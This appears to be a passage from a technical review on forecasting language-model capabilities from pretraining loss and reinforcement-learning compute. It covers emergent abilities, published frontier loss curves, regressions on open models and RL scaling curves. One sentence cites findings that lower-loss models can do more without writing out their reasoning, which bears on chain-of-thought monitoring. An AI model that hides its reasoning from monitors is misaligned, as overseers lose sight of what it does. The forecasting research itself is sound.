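A developer that finds such a threshold and keeps the same data and tokens can forecast when the loss of its next run will pass 2.2, and so when the model should begin to improve on those four tests. The threshold is of little use for other developers' models, which use different text and tokens. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model on one public text, but even then the threshold can differ between models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared two generations of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training data. On the same held-out text, the newer generation began to improve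 on MMLU at a higher loss.

A forecaster has no loss threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown. Scores that stay flat down to a loss of 2.3 look the same whether improvement will begin at 2.2, at 1.8 or never. Du and colleagues say that nothing guarantees further tipping points in larger models.

Adding a break to the formula doesn't solve this. Hu, Pan and colleagues, who developed the NeuNeu forecaster, also tested "broken" scaling laws, which let a curve change direction once. Even when given the true future loss, these laws had a lower error than an ordinary S-shaped curve on only four of ten standard tests.

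Some experiments suggest that models also change abruptly inside. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted suddenly at the same point in training. The paper interprets this as a genuine reorganisation of the model, since none of these measures has a pass mark. However, the models were small, and detecting such a shift as it happens is much easier than forecasting it.

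### Measuring very rare successes

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 1,000 will both usually score zero on a 100-question test, although the second succeeds ten times as often. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such differences with a method called PassUntil, which makes a model attempt each question until it has passed once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts.

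They fitted these rates with

P(N) = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. The formula follows from the scaling law for loss if the loss on every token of the correct answer shrinks towards zero at the same rate. Taking the logarithm of −log P then gives a straight line against log N, which the researchers can extend to larger models.

The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the models with up to 1.5 billion to forecast the scores of the largest. Average scores can hide progress on hard questions, so they also fitted a curve to each question. On the programming test HumanEval, this gave a forecast of 5.987 per cent for the first series, where the true rate was 5.990, and 4.40 per cent for the second, where it was 4.28. On Emoji Movie, which asks for the film that a row of emojis represents,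 the forecast of 0.31 per cent was 19 per cent higher than the true rate of 0.26.

The nearly perfect result is thus the best of several, and the forecasts did not extend far beyond the models used in the fit. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the target took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest of them. All the success rates were also below 6 per cent, so the experiment tested only the beginning of the rise, not the steep part. PassUntil can't handle multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses would obscure the tiny differences it is meant to detect. It also needs an efficient way to check an enormous number of answers.

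On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success grew faster with model size than the formula allows. Hu, Liu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curves.

The researchers prove that if each step of a task follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. So the acceleration can't come from tasks having many steps. The researchers propose instead that a model contains several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a mechanism which is weak in small models can improve faster than the others and become the main one in large models. This fits the curves better, but they say they have not shown that it happens inside the models. If it does, even precise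 measurements of small models could give a forecast that is much too low.

### Fine-tuning smaller models on the task

Snell and colleagues tried to predict the turning point itself using only models that had not reached it. Fine-tuning a model on a task lets it rise above chance at a higher pretraining loss than it could with a few examples in the prompt. The more fine-tuning data it gets, the earlier it improves. They described each curve with

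score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score before improvement begins, A is the slope afterwards, and E is the loss at the turning point. They then modelled how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

To predict when an ordinary model will start to improve, they fitted A, B, k, α and C to the fine-tuned models and set D to the small number of examples in a normal prompt.

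They fitted the method to checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. It predicted the loss at the turning point to within 0.1 on all four tests. They then left out later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method worked. It worked across increases in compute of up to 4.3 times for MMLU and 3.9 times for GSM8K, but only 2.3 times for CoLA, a test of grammar, and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast covered a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but only for problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

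An error of 0.1 in loss is a large margin. In the researchers' conversion for Llama 2, a reduction of about 0.15 corresponds to an increase from 70 to 325 billion parameters. Many of their errors were well below 0.1, but they chose tests on which larger models were already known to improve. The experiment therefore shows that the method can estimate when an ability will appear, but not whether it can recognise an ability that never will.

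Snell and colleagues also predicted that performance on APPS, a hard programming test, would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16 per cent of APPS problems, and checking the prediction would require a larger model trained on the same data. They also caution that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

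An option that needs less compute is to look for partial progress with the proxy metrics of Patel and colleagues, which can improve while a model still fails the whole task. In a separate experiment, they used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to rank 25 training datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would score after training on each. Ranking with their metrics was as accurate as ranking by small models' test scores and took about 10,000 times less compute. The result shows that very small models can contain information about later performance that their test scores don't reflect, although choosing the better dataset is easier than predicting when an ability will appear.

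## Loss and capability in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

Researchers have tested most forecasting methods on small open models, because the largest developers kept their losses private. OpenAI published the losses of its base models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Outsiders can now compare loss with capability over several generations of frontier models. For nearly three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's models became far more capable while their loss barely changed. In 2026 their loss began to fall fast, but capability scores continued on their existing trend.

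### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki argues that AI systems get most of their intelligence from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. If so, the base model's loss should be a good guide to how capable a developer can eventually make the model.

OpenAI measured 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same held-out code from its own codebase. According to Weights & Biases' summary of OpenAI's remarks on GPT-4.5, OpenAI trusts such text more than public benchmarks because benchmark questions often appear in large models' training data.

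overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main losses that Pachocki gives. The abilities that Pachocki links to them come from 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gives to the true next token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 0.37 | Fluent conversation |
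| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 0.40 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.45 | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 0.47 | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.51 | Further transformative abilities (forecast) |

The last row is Pachocki's expectation for future models. It doesn't specify the abilities, and according to 杨, Pachocki thinks nobody has tests for them yet.

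Equal reductions in loss don't necessarily bring equal gains in ability. Some of the loss is unavoidable, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how much. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 13 per cent of the avoidable loss if the unavoidable part were 0.30, but 38 per cent if it were 0.60. Pachocki expects that as loss nears the unavoidable level, tiny reductions could bring very large jumps in intelligence.

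The abilities in the table also depended on post-training. The base models of GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had almost the same loss, but o1 came out a year and a half later, after OpenAI had learned to train models to reason at length. According to Pachocki, GPT-4's pretraining made the later reasoning models possible. But nobody in 2023 could have predicted o1's abilities from GPT-4's loss.

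### The acceleration in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The lines meet in February 2026. If L₀ is the loss where they meet and t is the time in years since then (negative for earlier dates), the fit is

L = L₀ − 0.022 × t before February 2026

L = L₀ − 0.156 × t afterwards

The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and just under one at the new rate. The chart also includes an unreleased internal model, which the three researchers left out of the fit.

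The exact ratio is much less certain than the change of pace. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates run from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The old rate is so low that small changes to it change the ratio a lot. With a new rate of 0.156 a year, for example, the ratio is four if the old rate was 0.039 and about ten if it was 0.016.

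A straight line also fits the earlier period badly. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, and the fitted line takes more than three years to fall that far. After that, loss stayed nearly flat. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had a loss close to GPT-4's almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the main exception, and GPT-5.5 had a similar loss to GPT-4.5. The new rate is also weakly supported, because it comes from the few models that OpenAI released in about nine months.

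OpenAI plotted the losses by date, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger runs. The scaling curves of the coding start-up Magic suggest that larger runs don't explain all of it. Magic's loss on private code fell by 4 per cent when it used ten times as much compute. At that rate, going from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than 10,000 times as much compute, far more than any company could add in a year. The comparison is rough because Magic uses different code, tokens and methods, but better methods or more suitable data probably caused much of the fall.

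OpenAI may also have been catching up on pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, argues that public information already explains most of the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had much more compute than it had used for earlier pretraining runs, so it could scale up in quick steps. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a very large run of three to four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account, but treats it as the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

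Some of the acceleration could come from the way OpenAI measured loss. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. As Ivanov summarises the argument, newer models train on more code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. Since OpenAI used the same text for every model, an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses together and leave the trend mostly intact. A change in the training data, which is Ord's concern, could still distort the trend.

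Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If the new method produced 5 per cent fewer tokens from the same code, a loss of 0.90 for GPT-4o would correspond to 0.855 per GPT-4 token, and the apparently flat period would contain a substantial improvement. The loss would still have fallen quickly in 2026, but the contrast with earlier years would be smaller.

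According to 杨, Pachocki says AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and overfeed.news reports the prediction that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. If the company has mostly been catching up on delayed work, the fall should slow once it catches up, and at the old rate the same drop would take almost three years.

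Anthropic's curve offers some help in choosing between the two explanations. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values. In an update reported by Techkoll, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's account, because Anthropic would have no backlog to clear if it never fell behind. But AI could also have sped up research at both companies while OpenAI caught up on delayed work.

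### Similar losses and very different scores

According to Techkoll, Kaplan concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability with almost no change in pretraining loss. The table gives examples from Kaplan's article, with the figures that oaoage reports. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
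|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002, which raises the typical probability of the true token from 0.405 to 0.406. The losses are so close that the three models may well have the same base model or very similar ones. Someone who saw only the loss would have expected them to be about equally capable.

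GPT-4.5 is a more serious problem for loss as a measure of capability, because it scored 12 points lower than o3 even though its base model predicted code better than o3's did. OpenAI had trained o3, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering.

GPT-4o is the fairer comparison for GPT-4.5, since neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored 10 points higher. We can't tell from one pair of models how much a given reduction in loss raises the score, but the comparison suggests that lower loss still brought greater capability when post-training was broadly similar.

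Anthropic's three models gained 10 points between June 2024 and February 2025 at nearly the same loss. Seven of those points came between Claude 3.6 and Claude 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

Kaplan chose these examples to show where loss fails to predict capability, and they come from the period when developers were first using reinforcement learning on a large scale, so they don't show how often it fails. However, the similar losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggest that OpenAI's models kept improving in the same way until late 2025.

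### Why capability scores did not accelerate in 2026

Techkoll reports that METR found no acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores in 2026, either in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. The scores should have accelerated if loss were the main influence on capability.

Capability had accelerated earlier, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90 per cent faster from April 2024 than before. METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, accelerated by 40 per cent from October 2024. Both changes came around the time reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

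nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), shows that the 2024 acceleration occurred in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that this may be a later instance of the same reinforcement learning effect, while others attribute it to coding agents that help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, each company's scores accelerated when it changed its post-training, regardless of its loss at the time.

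On 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the missing break in 2026. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how effectively they use many output tokens. A model that uses them well can try an approach, check it and start again. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even if the loss hardly changes. The researchers think the balance between the two skills has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Since models can write long outputs in the tests behind both indices, the indices include progress of either kind.

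Suppose that in 2025 better use of long outputs adds 12 points to an index and lower loss adds 1, and that in 2026 they add 6 and 7. The index rises by 13 points in both years, even though the loss falls much faster in 2026.

This explanation holds only if progress in using long outputs slowed at about the time loss began to fall faster. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and compute from post-training to pretraining, but the example shows only that the two trends are compatible. METR says such notes are unfinished work, have had less review than its research reports, and don't necessarily represent its view.

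One way to test whether the earlier gains came largely from using more output is to limit how much a model can write or try. Epoch AI found no acceleration around 2024 in an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. This is what one would expect if the explanation were right. Epoch AI suggests a related reason, that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. It also cautions that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation when answering all arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. If METR's researchers are right, tests that restrict output should show an unusually large improvement in OpenAI's models in 2026.

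The ECI could also hide a change because its scale is arbitrary, and a different scale could make a straight trend look bent or a bent one look straight. Pretraining loss has a definite mathematical meaning, but each reduction of 0.01 may not add the same amount of ability. A mismatch between the two trends is therefore weaker evidence than the mismatches between individual models, because o3 beats GPT-4.5 on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

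### A floor without a ceiling

Kaplan says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and that reinforcement learning can then add a great deal. This suggests that a low loss indicates a model's minimum capability but not its maximum. If a new OpenAI model were known to have a loss of 0.90, one could expect it to be at least about as capable as GPT-4o, which scored 127, but could not rule out a score of 149 or higher.

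The minimum score expected of models at or below a given loss has to come from models with little post-training, such as GPT-4o. o3's score of 149 is too high to be the minimum for models with a loss of 0.902 or less, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. GPT-4.5 comfortably passed the minimum based on GPT-4o.

Even this floor depends on the text used to measure the loss. A model trained mainly on code can reach a low loss on code without a matching improvement in other skills. Lourie and colleagues found that models with the same loss on programming languages scored very differently on HellaSwag, depending on their training data. OpenAI's losses are therefore better evidence of a minimum ability in programming than in, say, biology. The floor also holds only if the new model's post-training is at least as good as that of the models used for comparison, and if its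 developer kept the test text out of its training data.

Nobody can predict a specific minimum level of capability at a loss that no model has yet reached. A model with a loss of 0.70 should be at least as capable as a similarly trained model with a loss of 0.76, but the measurements so far can't show how much more capable it will be.

If post-training mainly harnesses abilities that the base model already has, as Pachocki believes, each base model limits how much post-training can improve it. Current evidence doesn't show where that limit is. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 at a loss of about 0.90, and GPT-5.2 improved on o3 at a similar loss.

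Ivanov argues that a model with a high loss can still be capable. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. Developers are unlikely to release such a model, but less obvious changes could also raise the loss without reducing capability.

### Progress at a fixed loss in open models

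Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise at a fixed loss, but not how fast it usually does. Ivanov estimated the rate with a regression on 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. The fitted equation has the form

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The loss is measured on the base model, and the ECI score on the finished reasoning model. The constant c is the difference in ECI between two models that have equally good base models but were released a year apart. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in ECI scores (R² = 0.90).

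Ivanov compared the gain of 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss with the rise in the best open-weight score over the same era, which was 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52 per cent as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Lower loss would account for roughly the other half of the frontier's progress. If the result carried over to closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

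Patel and colleagues found a weaker relationship than Ivanov did, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the loss of 18 reasoning models and their scores on difficult tests. However, they measured loss after post-training, while Ivanov used the base models. Ivanov also included the release date, covered much larger models, and predicted one score that combines many benchmarks. Combining benchmarks removes some of the noise, and the release date accounts for improvements that don't show up in loss. Ivanov's R² of 0.90 is for the whole equation, so loss alone may not predict the scores well.

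Ivanov tested whether the choice of text mattered by measuring loss on three mixtures: web pages, code and miscellaneous text. All of it dated from after the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences in how models split text into tokens. The regression gave similar results for all three mixtures, which partly answers Ord's concern about code. But losses on individual datasets agreed less closely than losses on the mixtures, and OpenAI's held-out text comes from a single codebase. The regression also doesn't test whether OpenAI increased the share of code in its own training data.

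Nineteen models is a small sample, especially because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other. Newer models tend to have lower losses, which makes it hard to separate the effect of date from that of loss. When Ivanov restricted the data to one developer's models, the estimate changed more than in simpler checks, though the original 52 per cent still lay within the new estimate's margin of error. The regression leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine.

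The release date also reflects changes other than reinforcement learning. Anything that improved over those 18 months without lowering the loss, such as better fine-tuning examples or longer reasoning, contributes to the 6.9 points. The regression can't show how much each change contributed, or whether the gains would continue at the same rate with an ageing base model.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models. The share of progress that comes at a fixed loss has clearly varied at OpenAI. Nearly all the progress between GPT-4o and o3 came at a fixed loss, but the share was probably smaller in 2026 because loss was also falling. A cap on loss would change the share again, since developers would have more reason to spend effort on post-training.

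### Predicting which abilities will appear

OpenAI's publication supports Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki assigned abilities to losses after the models existed, and the forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify any ability. Earlier work had the same limitation. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on programming problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve, and Du and colleagues found their loss threshold for exam questions only after training models whose loss had fallen below it.

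Loss can still be informative about abilities in general. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still correlates with models' apparent performance in practice. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that models with lower base-model loss can consistently do more without writing out their reasoning.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that a developer can use loss as a warning without knowing which new abilities a model has. A model that predicts text much better than any before it probably has abilities that its predecessors lacked, so a new low in loss is a good reason to stop and test. This approach relies on tests to find particular abilities instead of forecasting them, which is difficult if, as Pachocki expects, some of the new abilities have no tests yet. It would also have given no warning of o3, because OpenAI had already reached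 almost the same loss with GPT-4o.

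## Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss can't reflect what reinforcement learning adds because, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on that stage. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for solving tasks instead of predicting text. The reward for a mathematics problem usually depends only on whether the final answer is right, even if the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning first. A model can therefore improve at long reasoning without improving at predicting ordinary text, which is how o3 could score far above GPT-4o at nearly the same loss.

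Patel and colleagues found that finished reasoning models' loss is only weakly related to their test scores, so measuring loss again after reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster needs measurements from the reinforcement learning itself, mainly the pass rate on held-out problems and the compute used so far.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested whether those numbers follow a predictable curve. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps the model attempted each of them 16 times. They fitted the average pass rate with

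R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. At twice C_mid, the model has made 67 per cent of its total gain if B is 1, and 80 per cent if B is 2.

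In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500, and extended it to 100,000. The fit predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and extended its curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. The later measurements closely followed both curves. Three repeated runs of the smaller model gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

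These forecasts started late in the runs. According to the published constants, the 8-billion-parameter model had already made 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and Scout had made 90 per cent by 16,000. The smaller model's pass rate could rise by at most about three more percentage points in the second half of its run. Predicting the ceiling was still an achievement, because the power law that researchers usually fit to pretraining got it badly wrong. Fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, and leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered that to 0.74.

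### Two runs that look alike early

Forecasting from earlier in a run is much harder. In an invented example, two runs start at a pass rate of 20 per cent. One has a ceiling of 60 per cent, a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1.5. The other has a ceiling of 70 per cent, a C_mid of 5,400 GPU-hours and a B of 1.36.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, ceiling of 60% | Pass rate, ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|
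| 1,500 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| 2,000 | 30.4 | 30.3 |
| 3,000 | 35.7 | 35.5 |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 | 49.6 | 51.5 |
| 16,000 | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| 100,000 | 59.7 | 69.1 |

Between 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours, the pass rates differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points. Random error in a single measurement, with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, could be larger than that. So a forecaster at 4,000 GPU-hours would have almost no basis for choosing between the two ceilings, although the runs end more than nine points apart.

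Early results from real runs can also understate how well a training setup will eventually do. When Khatri and colleagues used larger batches, the model learned more slowly but had a higher ceiling, 0.645 compared with 0.610. Someone who compared the runs early would have picked the smaller batches.

Small technical choices can also change the ceiling. In an early version of the training method, calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The curve also assumes that training stays stable, but with several methods it didn't. One became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers reached the length limit before they were finished. Khatri and colleagues recommend watching the share of unfinished answers as a warning sign.

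### Other formulas and other tasks

In a simpler formula, the pass rate rises by the same amount each time compute increases tenfold. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this formula with the S-shaped curve in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using a model with 14 billion parameters. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, then trained to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both fitted those first steps almost perfectly and were often impossible to tell apart.

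After step 200, which formula gave better forecasts depended on the training problems. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving roughly in line with the simpler formula. When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems, average scores levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted, and the simpler formula increasingly overestimated them. Forecasts were generally reliable for mathematics tests but much less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had mostly tested their curve on problems from the same collection as the training problems, which is an easier test.

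The simpler formula can hold for a long time. Microsoft AI designed its reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 to produce steady gains of this kind over many thousands of steps. But a pass rate can't rise forever, and forecasters can't tell where a curve will level off if it hasn't started to bend.

Forecasting from smaller models is another option. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and fitted

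log(F) = −k × log(C) + E

where F is the share of held-out problems that the model fails, and k and E are constants for each model size. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would reduce a failure rate of 50 per cent to about 40. The models with up to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted k for the largest one. Larger models learned faster, but the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters.

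This formula has no ceiling below 100 per cent, so it probably wouldn't fit runs as long as those of Khatri and colleagues. Tan and colleagues also found that training on mathematics improved coding and science only marginally, and that the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. An accurate forecast of the reward can therefore be a poor forecast of general ability.

### What the base model's loss can predict

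Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied both stages together using chess, where experiments are affordable and a program can check every move. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The results fit

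score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log10(C/C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference value of C. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each further tenfold increase in C.

Among models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, loss predicted the order of scores very well. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 after 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 after 10²⁰. Loss predicted scores better after extensive reinforcement learning than before it. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also tended to improve faster. The same pattern appeared in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematical text, but loss and tokens changed together in that run, so their effects can't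 be separated.

These results are compatible with the mismatch between GPT-4o and o3. Shen and colleagues used one set of pretraining data and one reinforcement learning method in each experiment, and they knew how much compute each model received. Two models with equal losses have the same f(L) but can still differ greatly in reinforcement learning compute, C. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased this compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Loss can therefore help a developer choose which base model to train further, but predicting the finished model's score also requires knowing the later compute and method.

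Shen and colleagues could not reliably estimate ceilings from most of their runs because the runs ended before the curves flattened. Only the 20-million-parameter model had enough data for a reliable estimate, and its ceiling followed pretraining loss.

Testing a base model with many attempts per problem may reveal more about its potential gains from reinforcement learning than its loss does. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally also had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that pass@k with a large k was a good guide to which fine-tuned model would end up best. Loss on held-out fine-tuning examples, which are much closer to the task than ordinary text, was also a good guide. The models' ordinary scores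 could be misleading because repeated fine-tuning raised them even as the models overfitted and had less to gain from reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also reviews evidence that post-training depends on the range of successful answers a base model can produce, as well as on its loss.

If reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more common, as Pachocki's view of post-training suggests, the base model's pass@k would be close to a ceiling on what the trained model could solve. Cheng and colleagues mostly found results consistent with this in mathematics, where training increased the number of problems solved on the first attempt but reduced the number solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. The base model might also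 have found those solutions with more attempts, but a forecaster who treated 34 per cent as the limit would have underestimated the trained model.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for such differences. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning (RL) raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

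### More computation at the time of use

A model's score can keep rising after all training has ended, because users can let it reason for longer or make more attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of solving it within 16 attempts and is almost certain to solve it within 1,024. The trained model in the BoxNet experiment solved 9.9 per cent of problems on the first attempt, about a fifth of the share it solved within 1,024 attempts. These figures depend on somebody being able to recognise a correct answer. This is easy when the answer is a program that can be run against good tests, but many tasks have no such check.

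A forecast of the pass rate on one attempt isn't enough to predict the pass rate over many attempts. Suppose two models each have an average pass rate of 50 per cent. One always solves half the problems and never solves the others, so it stays at 50 per cent however many attempts it gets. The other has an even chance on every problem and solves nearly all of them within 16 attempts. A forecaster needs the success rate on each problem, especially the hard ones, where rare successes matter most.

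The number of attempts also changes how much reinforcement learning appears to add. In the chess experiments, it substantially raised scores on a single attempt, but for the larger models the share of problems solved within 16 attempts barely changed and sometimes fell slightly. Further pretraining often raised that share more. A forecast therefore has to specify how much computation the model will get when people use it, which can't be determined from a developer's training records.

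### What a developer would have to report

An outsider forecasting this stage would need the pass rate on a fixed set of held-out problems, measured regularly from the start of reinforcement learning. The average reward during training is a poor substitute because the training problems may change. Khatri and colleagues drop a problem once the model solves it at least 90 per cent of the time, so the remaining problems are harder on average, and the average reward could fall even as the model improves. The outsider would also need the curve from a finished run with the same method, because the early part of a curve may not show where the pass rate will level off.

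Compute figures for reinforcement learning should include generating attempts as well as updating parameters. In Khatri and colleagues' usual set-up, 64 of 80 chips generated attempts and 16 updated the model. Reinforcement learning can also have a large effect while using a small share of training compute. They put its compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, at 3.75 per cent of that used in pretraining, so it would barely have changed a figure for total training compute. The planned length of the run matters as much as the compute spent so far, and so do any planned changes to the batch size, answer length or mix of tasks.

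What a rising reward shows about a model's abilities depends on the tasks used in training. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, so a reward curve for mathematics and code is weak evidence about other skills. Even within the subject used for training, gains on held-out problems may not carry over to other benchmarks. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled.

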